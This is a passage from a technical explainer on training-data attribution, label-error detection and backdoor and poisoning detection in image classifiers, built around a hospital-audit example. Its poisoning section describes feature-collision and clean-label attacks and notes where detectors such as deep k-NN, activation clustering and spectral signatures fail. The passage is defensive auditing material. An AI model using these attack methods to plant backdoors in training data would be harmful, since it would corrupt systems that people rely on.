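The gradients are now those of the loss, and *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A negative value means the network would do better on the test image without the example. For the two identical photographs, the estimate is correctly zero for each, as long as the penalty counts as part of each example's loss.

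The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Their Hessians are also too large to invert, so programs approximate the inverse and add a damping term to keep the calculation stable.

| Method | How it measures similarity | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Features in the last layer | The encoder and all the other coefficients |
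| Path kernel | Gradients over the whole training run | The path that the weights took |
| Tangent-kernel surrogate | Gradients at one set of weights | Those gradients |
| Influence function | Loss gradients at the final weights, adjusted for curvature | The curvature around the final weights |

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that plain feature similarity also measures a very limited kind of removal or addition effect, namely the effect of adding one example to the loss and training a linear last layer for a single step.

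### What the early tests found

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They measured agreement mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, near 0 if unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. To save time, they removed the example and continued training from the finished weights, usually for about 6% of the original steps.

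On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with an L2 penalty and 0.51 for the same network without one. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The experiment on handwritten digits used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. The correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and only 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 0.36, but only 0.09 for a test image with a typical loss.

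On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but the comparison itself was unreliable at that scale. When they trained the network for two more passes over the full data, with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. The effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million would be hard to detect against a change that large. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to the experiments to learn why the method had seemed fragile, and examined the procedures researchers use to validate it.

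To explain the disagreement with retraining, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split it into five parts and measured each. Calculation errors from the linear extrapolation and the approximate inverse were small. Most of the disagreement came from differences in what was estimated: retraining starts from random weights, the damping term keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and training has usually stopped before it converged. When training has stopped early, retraining without a photograph also gives the network more time to learn the others.

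Influence functions came much closer to the solution of a different problem, the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j}D_j\big(f_\theta(x_j),f_{\theta^s}(x_j)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, and $D_j$ grows as the output on training example *j* moves away from the trained network's output. The minus sign pushes the loss on example *i* up. In plain terms, the network gets worse at this one example while changing its other answers and its weights as little as possible. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples of handwritten digits, one at a time, and obtained these Spearman correlations with the influence estimates:

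| Network | Retrained from its initial weights | Retrained from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45 can easily arise by chance, so the first column shows no relation to retraining. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the solution to the proximal problem, not the result of retraining, and that these estimates still help to find mislabeled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same reinterpretation for much larger models. However, an auditor who has to show that a photograph's effect is gone needs a comparison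 with a network that was never trained on it, which the proximal problem doesn't provide because it starts from the network trained on all the examples.

### Predicting retraining more accurately

These results no longer mark the limit of what is possible. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence of each example by differentiating through the entire training run. They give every example *i* an importance weight $v_i$, equal to 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent, and treat the trained network's loss on a test image as a function *F* of all these weights. The prediction for a changed training set is

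$$\hat F(v)=F(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_i}\,(v_i-1)$$

Older influence functions approximate the derivative from the curvature at the end of training. MAGIC computes it exactly by working backward through the training steps and adding up each example's effect at each step.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training examples, retrained, and repeated this with other random subsets. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, averaged over test examples. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier methods about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the others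 were off by orders of magnitude.

Part of the gap comes from the test. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, so the task was to predict what one particular run would have produced. The earlier methods estimate an average over many runs and cannot predict how a single run will differ from it. An auditor asking about the network the hospital actually uses needs predictions for that particular run, but exact unlearning is defined over the whole distribution of networks that training might produce. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs covers that second case but takes more compute.

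MAGIC requires a separate calculation for each test image. Each calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so explaining 100 diagnoses would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. The same computation could instead be used to retrain the network without each of several hundred suspect groups. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by estimating the influence of all the training examples on all the test images from a small number of such calculations. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have proportionate effects. Standard procedures often have to be modified to meet this condition, which an auditor cannot do for a network that somebody else has already trained.

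MAGIC adds up the separate effects of deleted examples, and so its accuracy falls as the deleted share grows toward 20%. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also assumes that effects add up, in both versions it compares. This assumption fails for redundant examples. Removing either of the two identical photographs alone has no effect, so the predicted effect of removing both is zero, although removing both loses all the evidence they gave. The same could happen with the 50 photographs with a blue square in the hospital's poisoned set, since 49 of them may be enough to keep the backdoor working. Each would then receive a low score, and an auditor who relied on the scores would leave them in.

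*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits a model of how examples interact, so it can represent groups of examples that are redundant or that only have an effect together. One version had the lowest error among the methods compared in predicting the effect of removing examples jointly. The effect of removing a set is also easier to predict if only a last layer was trained, on top of a frozen encoder. The loss is then normally convex, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes corrections that are much more accurate for whole sets than the classical formula. The layer is also small enough that the auditor can often just retrain it.

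### Whether the ranking finds bad data

A method can be poor at predicting the effects of retraining and still help find wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and horses, which reduced a logistic regression's test accuracy to 55%. A simulated inspector then checked the photographs in order of coefficient size, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Over five random splits, this order found as many wrong labels as influence functions did and gave higher test accuracy. Both methods did better than checking at random. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the test does not cover errors that have altered an encoder.

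This works while the network gives the wrong label a low probability, because the coefficient in $\alpha_i$ for an example's label is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives that label. If a photograph of a melanoma is mislabeled "benign" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.1, the coefficient is proportional to 0.9, and the photograph will be near the top of the list. But a large network that trains for long enough can memorize the error. Once it gives "benign" a probability of 0.99, the coefficient is proportional to 0.01, and the photograph ranks among the well-learned ones.

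Tracing mistakes on test images back to training examples can uncover other faults. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on animal photographs, and it misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest evidence against "antelope" included the same four training photographs, which had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant" but also showed antelopes. A person would have had little reason to check those four in particular. They are plausible causes of the mistakes, but only retraining without them would show whether they were responsible.

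Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested whether the highest-ranked training example makes sense to a person as a reason for the prediction. One test checked whether this example has the label the network predicted. In another, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test image. For a cat image, that means another cat rather than a frog from the same merged class. They also required the ranking to change when they replaced the trained network with a random one, because an explanation that doesn't depend on the network can't describe it.

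| Measure of relevance | Same label | Same original class | Ranking depends on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 | Yes |
| Dot product of loss gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Dot product of last-layer features | 0.579 | 0.284 | No |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Yes |

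Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product and the influence function favor examples with long gradients. The network fits these examples badly, and they can rank highest for many unrelated test images. This makes both measures less useful for explaining a single diagnosis, but it may help in finding wrong labels, because the network often fits mislabeled photographs badly. An auditor can also search for label errors by comparing each photograph with its nearest neighbors, without decomposing the network.

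### Testing a decomposition before relying on it

Suppose the auditor has an ordinary network trained on the hospital's 10,000 photographs, and a decomposition has flagged 120 of them. She can test the decomposition by removing some photographs, retraining the network and comparing the results with the predictions. Before retraining, she should choose the photographs and the test lesions and record the predicted changes. Her choice of photographs affects how well the predictions hold up. Basu and colleagues found good agreement for the most influential training images and much less for images at the 30th percentile. In a test on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) chose 50 training examples at random before calculating any scores.

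Deleting one photograph in 10,000 may have less effect than chance variation between runs, so she removes groups. She might draw 20 overlapping groups of 30 from the flagged photographs, and 10 random groups with the same size and mix of labels from the rest. The random groups are a control, since removing any 30 photographs changes the network somewhat. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) used such a control for image generators and found that random removal alone reduced the measured similarity of the images by 2 to 3%.

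She retrains without each group from three sets of initial weights, and trains three times on the full data for comparison, for a total of 93 runs. Within each comparison, the initial weights and the order of the remaining photographs should stay the same, as they did in *LoRIF*. At five minutes per run, the test takes about eight hours. If a run takes a week, she can freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer, but she won't learn how the photographs affected the encoder.

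For each test lesion, she compares the predicted and actual changes across the 20 flagged groups, checking their size as well as their order. With only 20 groups, a correlation of 0.3 on one lesion is weak evidence. She should include test lesions that resemble the flagged photographs, because an average over ordinary lesions can hide poor predictions on the ones for which the removal matters.

The level of agreement she needs depends on how she will use the scores. If she only uses them to choose which photographs a pathologist looks at first, she can skip the retraining and count the real errors among 50 flagged photographs and 50 random ones. If she wants to attribute a wrong diagnosis to a particular group, the predicted changes must at least have the right sign and roughly the right order. If she plans to edit the weights and claim that the photographs no longer influence the network,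 the predictions must also have the right size, including the prediction for removing all 120 photographs together. She can still use a decomposition that fails this last test to choose which photographs to leave out when she retrains the network.

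## Finding mislabeled examples

A classifier that stores its examples lets an auditor test every label without decomposing or retraining the model. For each stored photograph, she searches the memory for its nearest neighbors and takes a vote among their labels. She excludes the photograph itself from the search because it would match itself at distance zero and add its own label to the vote. If the winning label differs from the one on file, she flags the photograph for review. Checking all of ImageNet this way takes 1.28 million searches. The equivalent test for an ordinary network would require training 1.28 million networks, each without one photograph. Influence-based rankings only approximate the result of that test.

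### Checking labels against their neighbors

Wilson used this test in 1972 to clean training data. He compared each example with three neighbors and deleted it if its label disagreed with theirs. This procedure is now called Wilson editing.

Three neighbors are enough if errors are rare. Suppose there are two possible labels, 2% of the photographs are mislabeled at random, and all the photographs in some region should have the same label. A correctly labeled photograph in that region loses the vote only if at least two of its three neighbors are mislabeled, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If 20% of the photographs are mislabeled, it loses 10% of the time. Using 11 neighbors reduces that to about 1%.

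Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, applied the test to deep networks, with 500 neighbors for most image sets. They trained a preliminary network on the suspect data and used its label scores as feature vectors. They then dropped every example whose label disagreed with its neighbors' labels and trained a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, with a trusted set of 5% of the data and random errors in the remaining labels, filtering cut the test error by about a quarter, averaged over noise rates from 0 to 100%. Filtering did worse than some rival methods when the errors followed a fixed pattern from one class to another. Bahri and colleagues measured the final network's accuracy, not how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

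The preliminary network has also learned from the wrong labels, which can distort how it measures similarity. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) found that features from deep intermediate layers were better for correcting labels than the network's final scores. An encoder trained without labels, such as DINOv2, avoids this problem.

### Confident learning and loss-based methods

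Most current label-error detection uses a classifier's predicted probabilities instead of neighbors. Brodley and Friedl proposed a simple version in 1999: train a classifier on part of the data, predict the labels of the rest, and remove the examples whose labels disagree. Confident learning, which the program Cleanlab implements, refines this with a separate threshold for each label *c*:

$$t_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\hat p_{i,c}$$

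Here $n_c$ is the number of examples labeled *c*, and $\hat p_{i,c}$ is the probability that a network trained without example *i* assigns to label *c* for that example. If photographs labeled "malignant" get an average probability of 0.6 for that label, a photograph labeled "benign" that gets 0.7 for "malignant" counts as a probable error. The method uses the counts of probable errors to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. One variant flags that many examples, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability.

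Loss-based methods flag the examples that the network fits worst. They fail once a network has memorized its errors, so several newer methods average over the whole training run, including the early part before memorization. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, averaged each label's probability over all passes through the data and scored an example by

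$$S_i=\max_{c\ne y_i}\log\bar p_{i,c}-\log\bar p_{i,y_i}$$

The score is positive if another label had a higher average probability than the recorded one. Pickler and colleagues compared this averaged margin with earlier methods by having each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels. Precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) then equals recall (the share of wrong labels that are flagged), so the table gives one figure for each method. The confident-learning column uses the variant described above.

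| Data and errors | Wrong labels | Loss at the end of training | Confident learning | Averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 86.7% | 66.9% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 50.7% | 36.9% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors, milder set | 9% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 76.6% |
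| CIFAR-10N, human errors, worst set | 40% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 67.7% | 61.6% | 71.6% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 56.2% | 55.3% | 64.9% |

Other variants of confident learning did better on some of these sets, but none matched the averaged margin on any of them. All three methods in the table found a smaller share of the human and real errors than of the random ones. Pickler and colleagues excluded methods that rely on a pretrained encoder, including neighbor tests. It is therefore unknown whether a visual memory would find more errors than the averaged margin.

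An auditor also doesn't know how many labels are wrong, and a detector's estimate can be far too low. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning, which needed four extra training runs, with a "label-swap audit" of the finished network. On CIFAR-100N, where 41.3% of the labels were wrong, confident learning estimated 34.7% and the audit estimated 19.2%.

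The estimates were worse still for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students spent about two years checking every label. They and the project lead found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning, run with eleven models, gave estimates of 2.0% to 6.0%. Between 40% and 57% of the pages it flagged had wrong or doubtful labels, but it found only 10% to 23% of all such pages. The most accurate model found the fewest. Many of the errors follow the same pattern throughout the collection, so a good model learns the pattern and confidently predicts the wrong label.

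### How many photographs a reviewer must check

Suppose again that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 photographs are mislabeled, a noise rate of 2%. A detector flags 60% of the wrong labels and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. It flags 120 real errors and 490 good photographs, so a reviewer checks 610 photographs, or about five for each error found. Checking at random would take 50. In general, with noise rate $\eta$, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

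$$\text{checks per error found}=1+\frac{f\,(1-\eta)}{r\,\eta}$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong, the same detector would need only 1.75 checks per error. Precision figures from heavily corrupted data therefore make a detector look better than it will be on a fairly clean collection. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports Cleanlab's results at four noise rates, from which the last column follows:

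| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-10 recall | ImageNet-100 precision | ImageNet-100 recall | ImageNet-100 checks per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.9% | 93.7% | 25.4% | 83.4% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 94.0% | 39.7% | 84.8% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 67.3% | 93.1% | 57.4% | 86.2% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 72.4% | 90.3% | 72.9% | 84.9% | 1.4 |

On ImageNet-100, false alarms make up 12% to 13% of the whole collection at every noise rate. Precision nearly triples as the noise rate rises only because there are more errors to find.

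In the hospital, 80 errors remain among the 9,390 photographs that the detector did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain only about eight or nine errors, so estimating how many the detector missed requires checking more photographs than it flagged.

### Counting wrong votes

A memory also records which entries it used for each decision, so an auditor can count how often a photograph's label counted toward a wrong answer. This measures something different from disagreement with neighbors. A mislabeled photograph disagrees with its own neighbors but does little harm if it is rarely among the neighbors of other photographs, while the label of a correctly labeled photograph on the border between two dog breeds can count toward hundreds of wrong answers.

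Geirhos and colleagues used the count to prune their visual memory. They queried the memory with every ImageNet training image, left out the image itself, and recorded how often each of the 100 neighbors contributed to a wrong decision. In hard pruning, they deleted the 26,257 images, about 2% of the memory, that had done so at least 128 times. In soft pruning, they kept every image but multiplied its voting weight by

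$$\gamma=\frac{1.75}{1+v}$$

where *v* is its number of wrong votes. An image with one wrong vote keeps 88% of its weight, and one with ten keeps 16%. Images with no wrong votes keep their full weight.

With rank voting, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.7% after hard pruning and to 84.1% after soft pruning. With plurality voting, it rose from 83.2% to 83.3% after hard pruning and to 83.6% after soft pruning.

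Geirhos and colleagues did not test why soft pruning helped more, but how the two methods work suggests some reasons. Hard pruning leaves an image with 127 wrong votes at full strength. It is also more likely to delete images that are retrieved often. Each image is among the neighbors of about 100 others on average, so a mislabeled image that is retrieved an average number of times can't reach 128 wrong votes even if every vote is wrong. The images that do reach 128 may also have cast many correct votes, and deleting the images removes those votes too. Soft pruning reduces the influence of every image that has cast a wrong vote, but a doubtful image can still decide the result when the other neighbors are no better. If all the neighbors of a new image have ten wrong votes each, their weights shrink by the same factor and the result stays the same.

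Both gains are small. On 50,000 validation images, hard pruning corrected about 50 more decisions than it made wrong, and soft pruning about 250 more. Geirhos and colleagues chose the best number of neighbors for each method on those same images, so hard pruning's gain of 0.1 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Even after soft pruning, the memory is 2.2 points less accurate than the linear classifier on the same features. The experiment measured accuracy and did not check whether the pruned images were mislabeled, so it doesn't show how well vote counts detect labeling errors.

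### When the neighbors mislead

Bahri and colleagues proved when a neighbor test works for two labels. Apart from examples for which both labels are nearly equally likely, the vote will, with high probability, agree with an example's label exactly when that label is the more probable one for its features. This holds if the number of neighbors *k* lies in the range

$$\frac{K_l}{\Delta^2}\log^2\!\Big(\frac1\delta\Big)\log n\;\le\;k\;\le\;K_u\min\{S^D,\Delta^{D/\alpha}\}\,n$$

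The lower limit makes *k* large enough to average out chance variation, and the upper limit keeps the neighborhood small. *S* is the smallest distance between any two mislabeled examples, *D* is the number of dimensions, and *n* is the number of uncorrupted examples. $\Delta$ is the minimum amount by which the more probable label's probability must exceed one half, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the label probabilities change from place to place. $K_l$ and $K_u$ are constants.

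A neighbor test that works perfectly will still flag a melanoma that looks just like a harmless mole, because its label is correct but improbable. Correctly labeled examples from rare subgroups are especially likely to be flagged. Suppose the hospital has 12 photographs of a melanoma without dark pigment, all correctly labeled and surrounded by pictures of benign spots. Each of the 12 has at most 11 melanomas among its 25 nearest neighbors, so it loses the vote by at least 14 to 11 and gets flagged. If the auditor deletes them all, the classifier can no longer recognize that cancer. One sign of this failure is a group of flagged photographs that have the same label and lie close together. Another is that the flags disappear when she repeats the test with three neighbors.

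A batch of errors can produce the same pattern. If a clerk recorded 12 similar benign spots as malignant on one afternoon, the vote would also contradict their labels with 25 neighbors and support them with three. The vote cannot distinguish the two cases, so somebody with medical knowledge has to look at a few photographs from the group. The hospital's records may also help, since examples mislabeled in a batch often share a date, clerk or source.

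The distance *S* in the theorem measures how closely errors cluster. As two wrong labels move closer together, the upper limit on *k* falls until no value of *k* satisfies both limits. Bahri and colleagues illustrated this with 100 clean points and 100 mislabeled ones on a square grid. As they narrowed the grid, a vote among ten neighbors became less accurate, and they needed more clean points to make up for it.

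In large collections, the best sign of clustered errors is a random sample with many more errors than the detector estimated. Larson and colleagues checked a sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages, and their estimated error rate was within one percentage point of the rate the full review later found for the training pages. Confident learning, by contrast, underestimated the error rate on the test pages by a factor of two to six.

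Reviewers cannot settle flags between ambiguous classes without a rule. The original release of RVL-CDIP did not define its categories, and bank checks appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach wrote criteria that assign checks to "budget", because they were more common there. Their review then moved 1,846 pages from "invoice" to "budget" and 1,499 the other way. Many corrections in both directions between two classes suggest an unclear boundary, as do many close votes. Corrections that go mostly one way can come from errors with a definite cause, but they can also come from an unclear boundary. The review moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo" and only 92 the other way, although Larson and Leach describe that boundary as often unclear. An auditor should therefore write down the rule for a pair of classes before counting any of their flags as errors.

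Duplicates make a wrong label look well supported. In RVL-CDIP, the scanned text of 494 pages contains the phrase "image not available". Most of these pages are placeholders for missing documents, and 375 of the 494 are labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 such pages, none of which belongs to any of the 16 categories. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one of them. A neighbor test would probably pass most of the 375 and flag the others. Distances close to zero reveal such copies, so the auditor can leave out the whole group when she tests one of its members. In the hospital, she should leave out every photograph of the same lesion. If two copies of one photograph have different labels, at least one label must be wrong, and she can find that error without a vote.

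## Finding poisoned examples

Neighbor tests catch accidental labeling errors because most of them are scattered among correctly labeled photographs that outvote them. An attacker can instead insert dozens of similar examples, which become one another's nearest neighbors, so each one's label matches its neighbors' labels. If he knows the encoder, or can train a similar one, he can also adjust an image's pixels until the encoder produces the features he wants.

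Nor does he need a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, he changes only the pixels. The feature-collision attack, for example, aims at a single target image, such as one particular airplane that the classifier should call a frog. The attacker starts from an ordinary frog photograph $x_b$ and solves

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the airplane and $\Phi$ the encoder. The first term moves the features toward those of the airplane, and the second keeps the picture looking like the frog. In a visual memory, such images would become the airplane's neighbors and vote "frog". Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an inspection in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons.

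### The deep nearest-neighbor defense

A poisoned photograph of a frog can look normal to a person even though its nearest neighbors, measured by features in the network, are airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, detect such images by applying Wilson editing to features from the network's second-to-last layer. They remove every image whose label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbors, then train on the rest.

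The test catches poisoned images only if *k* is large compared with their number. Suppose 50 poisoned photographs labeled "benign" lie close together among malignant lesions. At *k* = 20, all 20 neighbors of each poisoned photograph are also poisoned, so its label wins by 20 votes to none. At *k* = 200, the other 49 vote "benign" and 151 clean neighbors vote "malignant", so the test removes it. The test starts removing it at *k* = 99. Peri and colleagues give the general rule that *k* should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. This can still fail when there are many classes. If four labels shared the 151 clean votes about equally, the 49 poisoned votes would still be the largest group. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, the neighbors usually had only two labels.

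Peri and colleagues tested the defense against feature collision on CIFAR-10, using 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. At *k* = 5,000, the number of images in each class, the defense removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images, and every attack failed. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images, or about 300 for each set of 50 poisoned ones. They then fine-tuned networks with only 500 images and tried an attack that surrounds the target with five poisoned images. Across 102 sets, the defense removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

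An auditor doesn't know how many images are poisoned, but she can choose a large *k*, since the defense kept working as *k* grew. A larger *k* also removes more clean images. Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class, which suits CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equal in size. In the hospital, setting *k* to 9,000 would flag every malignant photograph, because at most 999 of each one's neighbors could be malignant. Peri and colleagues' remedy for unequal classes is to copy images in the smaller classes until all classes are the same size. With only two classes, *k* must still stay well below twice the class size, because at that value the neighbors would include the whole collection. Copying also multiplies any poisoned images that carry the rare label. If the attacker labels his 50 photographs "malignant", copying them ninefold gives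 450, and *k* has to exceed twice that number, or 900.

Close spacing can also reveal a group of poisoned images. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of real ones, so the poisoned images lie very close together. Flagging every image whose average distance to its neighbors fell below a threshold found all the poisoned images in two data sets, with no false alarms. Another of their tests flags an image if the majority label among its *k* nearest neighbors differs from the majority among its 2*k* nearest. For the group of 50, this works at *k* = 60, because the nearest 60 are split 49–11 in favor of the poisoned label and the nearest 120 are split 71–49 against it. It fails at *k* = 20, because poisoned images fill both neighborhoods. Gulciftci and Gursoy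 designed these tests for this one attack. In the hospital, repeated photographs of the same lesion would also have unusually close neighbors, so the distance test could flag them too.

### Clusters and directions in the features

Other detectors look for a second group among the examples that share a label. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) first train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten dimensions, and divide them into two clusters with *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers. A stop sign with a sticker, labeled as a speed limit, activates the network differently from a real speed limit sign. When a tenth of the handwritten digits in each class were poisoned, the clusters separated them from the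 clean ones with 99.97% accuracy.

*k*-means also divides a clean class in two, so the auditor has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The most reliable check in these experiments was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. The new network gave 90% to 98% of the poisoned digits their original label. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation, and it helps because the smaller cluster in a clean class held at least 30% of the examples. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) adds a threshold to suppress false alarms in clean classes, but some remain.

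Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, they find the direction *v* along which the features vary most, and score every example by

$$\tau_i=\big((\Phi(x_i)-\bar\Phi)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average feature vector for that label. If poisoned examples differ enough from the others, they pull *v* toward themselves and get high scores. The auditor supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples in a class, removes 1.5 times that many from every class, and trains again.

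On CIFAR-10, with 250 poisoned images added to one class, this rule left few or none of them in most tests. In the worst reported case 57 remained, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. However, the rule removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images were clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned features satisfy

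$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of either group in any direction. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart. The hospital's 50 photographs with a blue square are 0.55% of those labeled benign, which raises the distance to 33. Detection can succeed with less separation than the proof requires, but rare poison is harder to find this way. Subtle triggers cause trouble too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean features poorly separated.

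### When the encoder has learned from the poison

Both of these methods depend on a network that has learned to use the trigger. When Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of the digits instead of the activations, accuracy dropped to 59%. Peri and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbor defense with encoders trained on clean data, which helped the defense because those encoders had not learned the trigger. An encoder trained on the poisoned images may learn to place them near other images with their assigned label, and the neighbor test would then miss them. Someone auditing a visual memory can run the neighbor test on the frozen encoder's features, then train a temporary network on the suspect photographs and search its activations for clusters. The auditor then deletes any poisoned examples from the memory and discards the temporary network. Deleting examples does not repair the memory's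 encoder if it was trained on the poisoned images.

Training on poison can also isolate the examples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, examined CLIP encoders trained on poisoned web data, where altering 0.01% of the images is enough for an almost perfect attack. The poisoned images had much sparser neighborhoods than the clean ones. Huang and colleagues measured this with several scores, including

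$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbor, and the sum runs over its *k* nearest neighbors. A score well above 1 means *q* is more isolated than the images around it. These scores detected the poison with high accuracy, while detectors designed for labeled data sometimes failed. Cleaning a web collection of about three million images took 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

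The score also depends on *k*. Suppose 50 poisoned images form a tight group far from everything else. At *k* = 20, each image's neighbors are all poisoned and about equally spaced, so its score is near 1. At *k* = 200, the neighbors include images outside the group, and the score can rise. Since poisoned images can be unusually crowded or unusually isolated, an auditor should inspect both extremes.

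### Tracing a wrong prediction

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a mistake by the finished classifier. In a visual memory, the auditor can look up the neighbors that voted for the wrong label. Suppose *k* is 20 and a melanoma with a blue square is classified as benign. The search returns 20 of the 50 poisoned photographs. If she deletes them and searches again, it returns another 20. Once she deletes those, only ten are left to vote, and the classifier may give the correct answer even though those ten are still in the memory. She should therefore keep searching after the mistake disappears, and also search around each poisoned photograph she deletes.

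A network with distributed storage keeps no record of votes. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute for cases where several organizations train a network together without sharing their data. It compares the loss gradient of the misclassified input with the gradients of the training examples, then adds up the highest similarity scores for each organization. An earlier method, Camel, approximately removes one organization's data at a time and checks whether the mistake disappears. Rose and colleagues showed that even exact removal can fail if two organizations hold copies of the same poisoned examples, because either set alone is enough to cause the mistake.

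Tracing can start only after an incident, so it comes too late to help the patient whose lesion was misread. It also returns suspected examples for every ordinary mistake that poisoning didn't cause, so someone has to check the photographs before deleting them.

### Starting from verified examples

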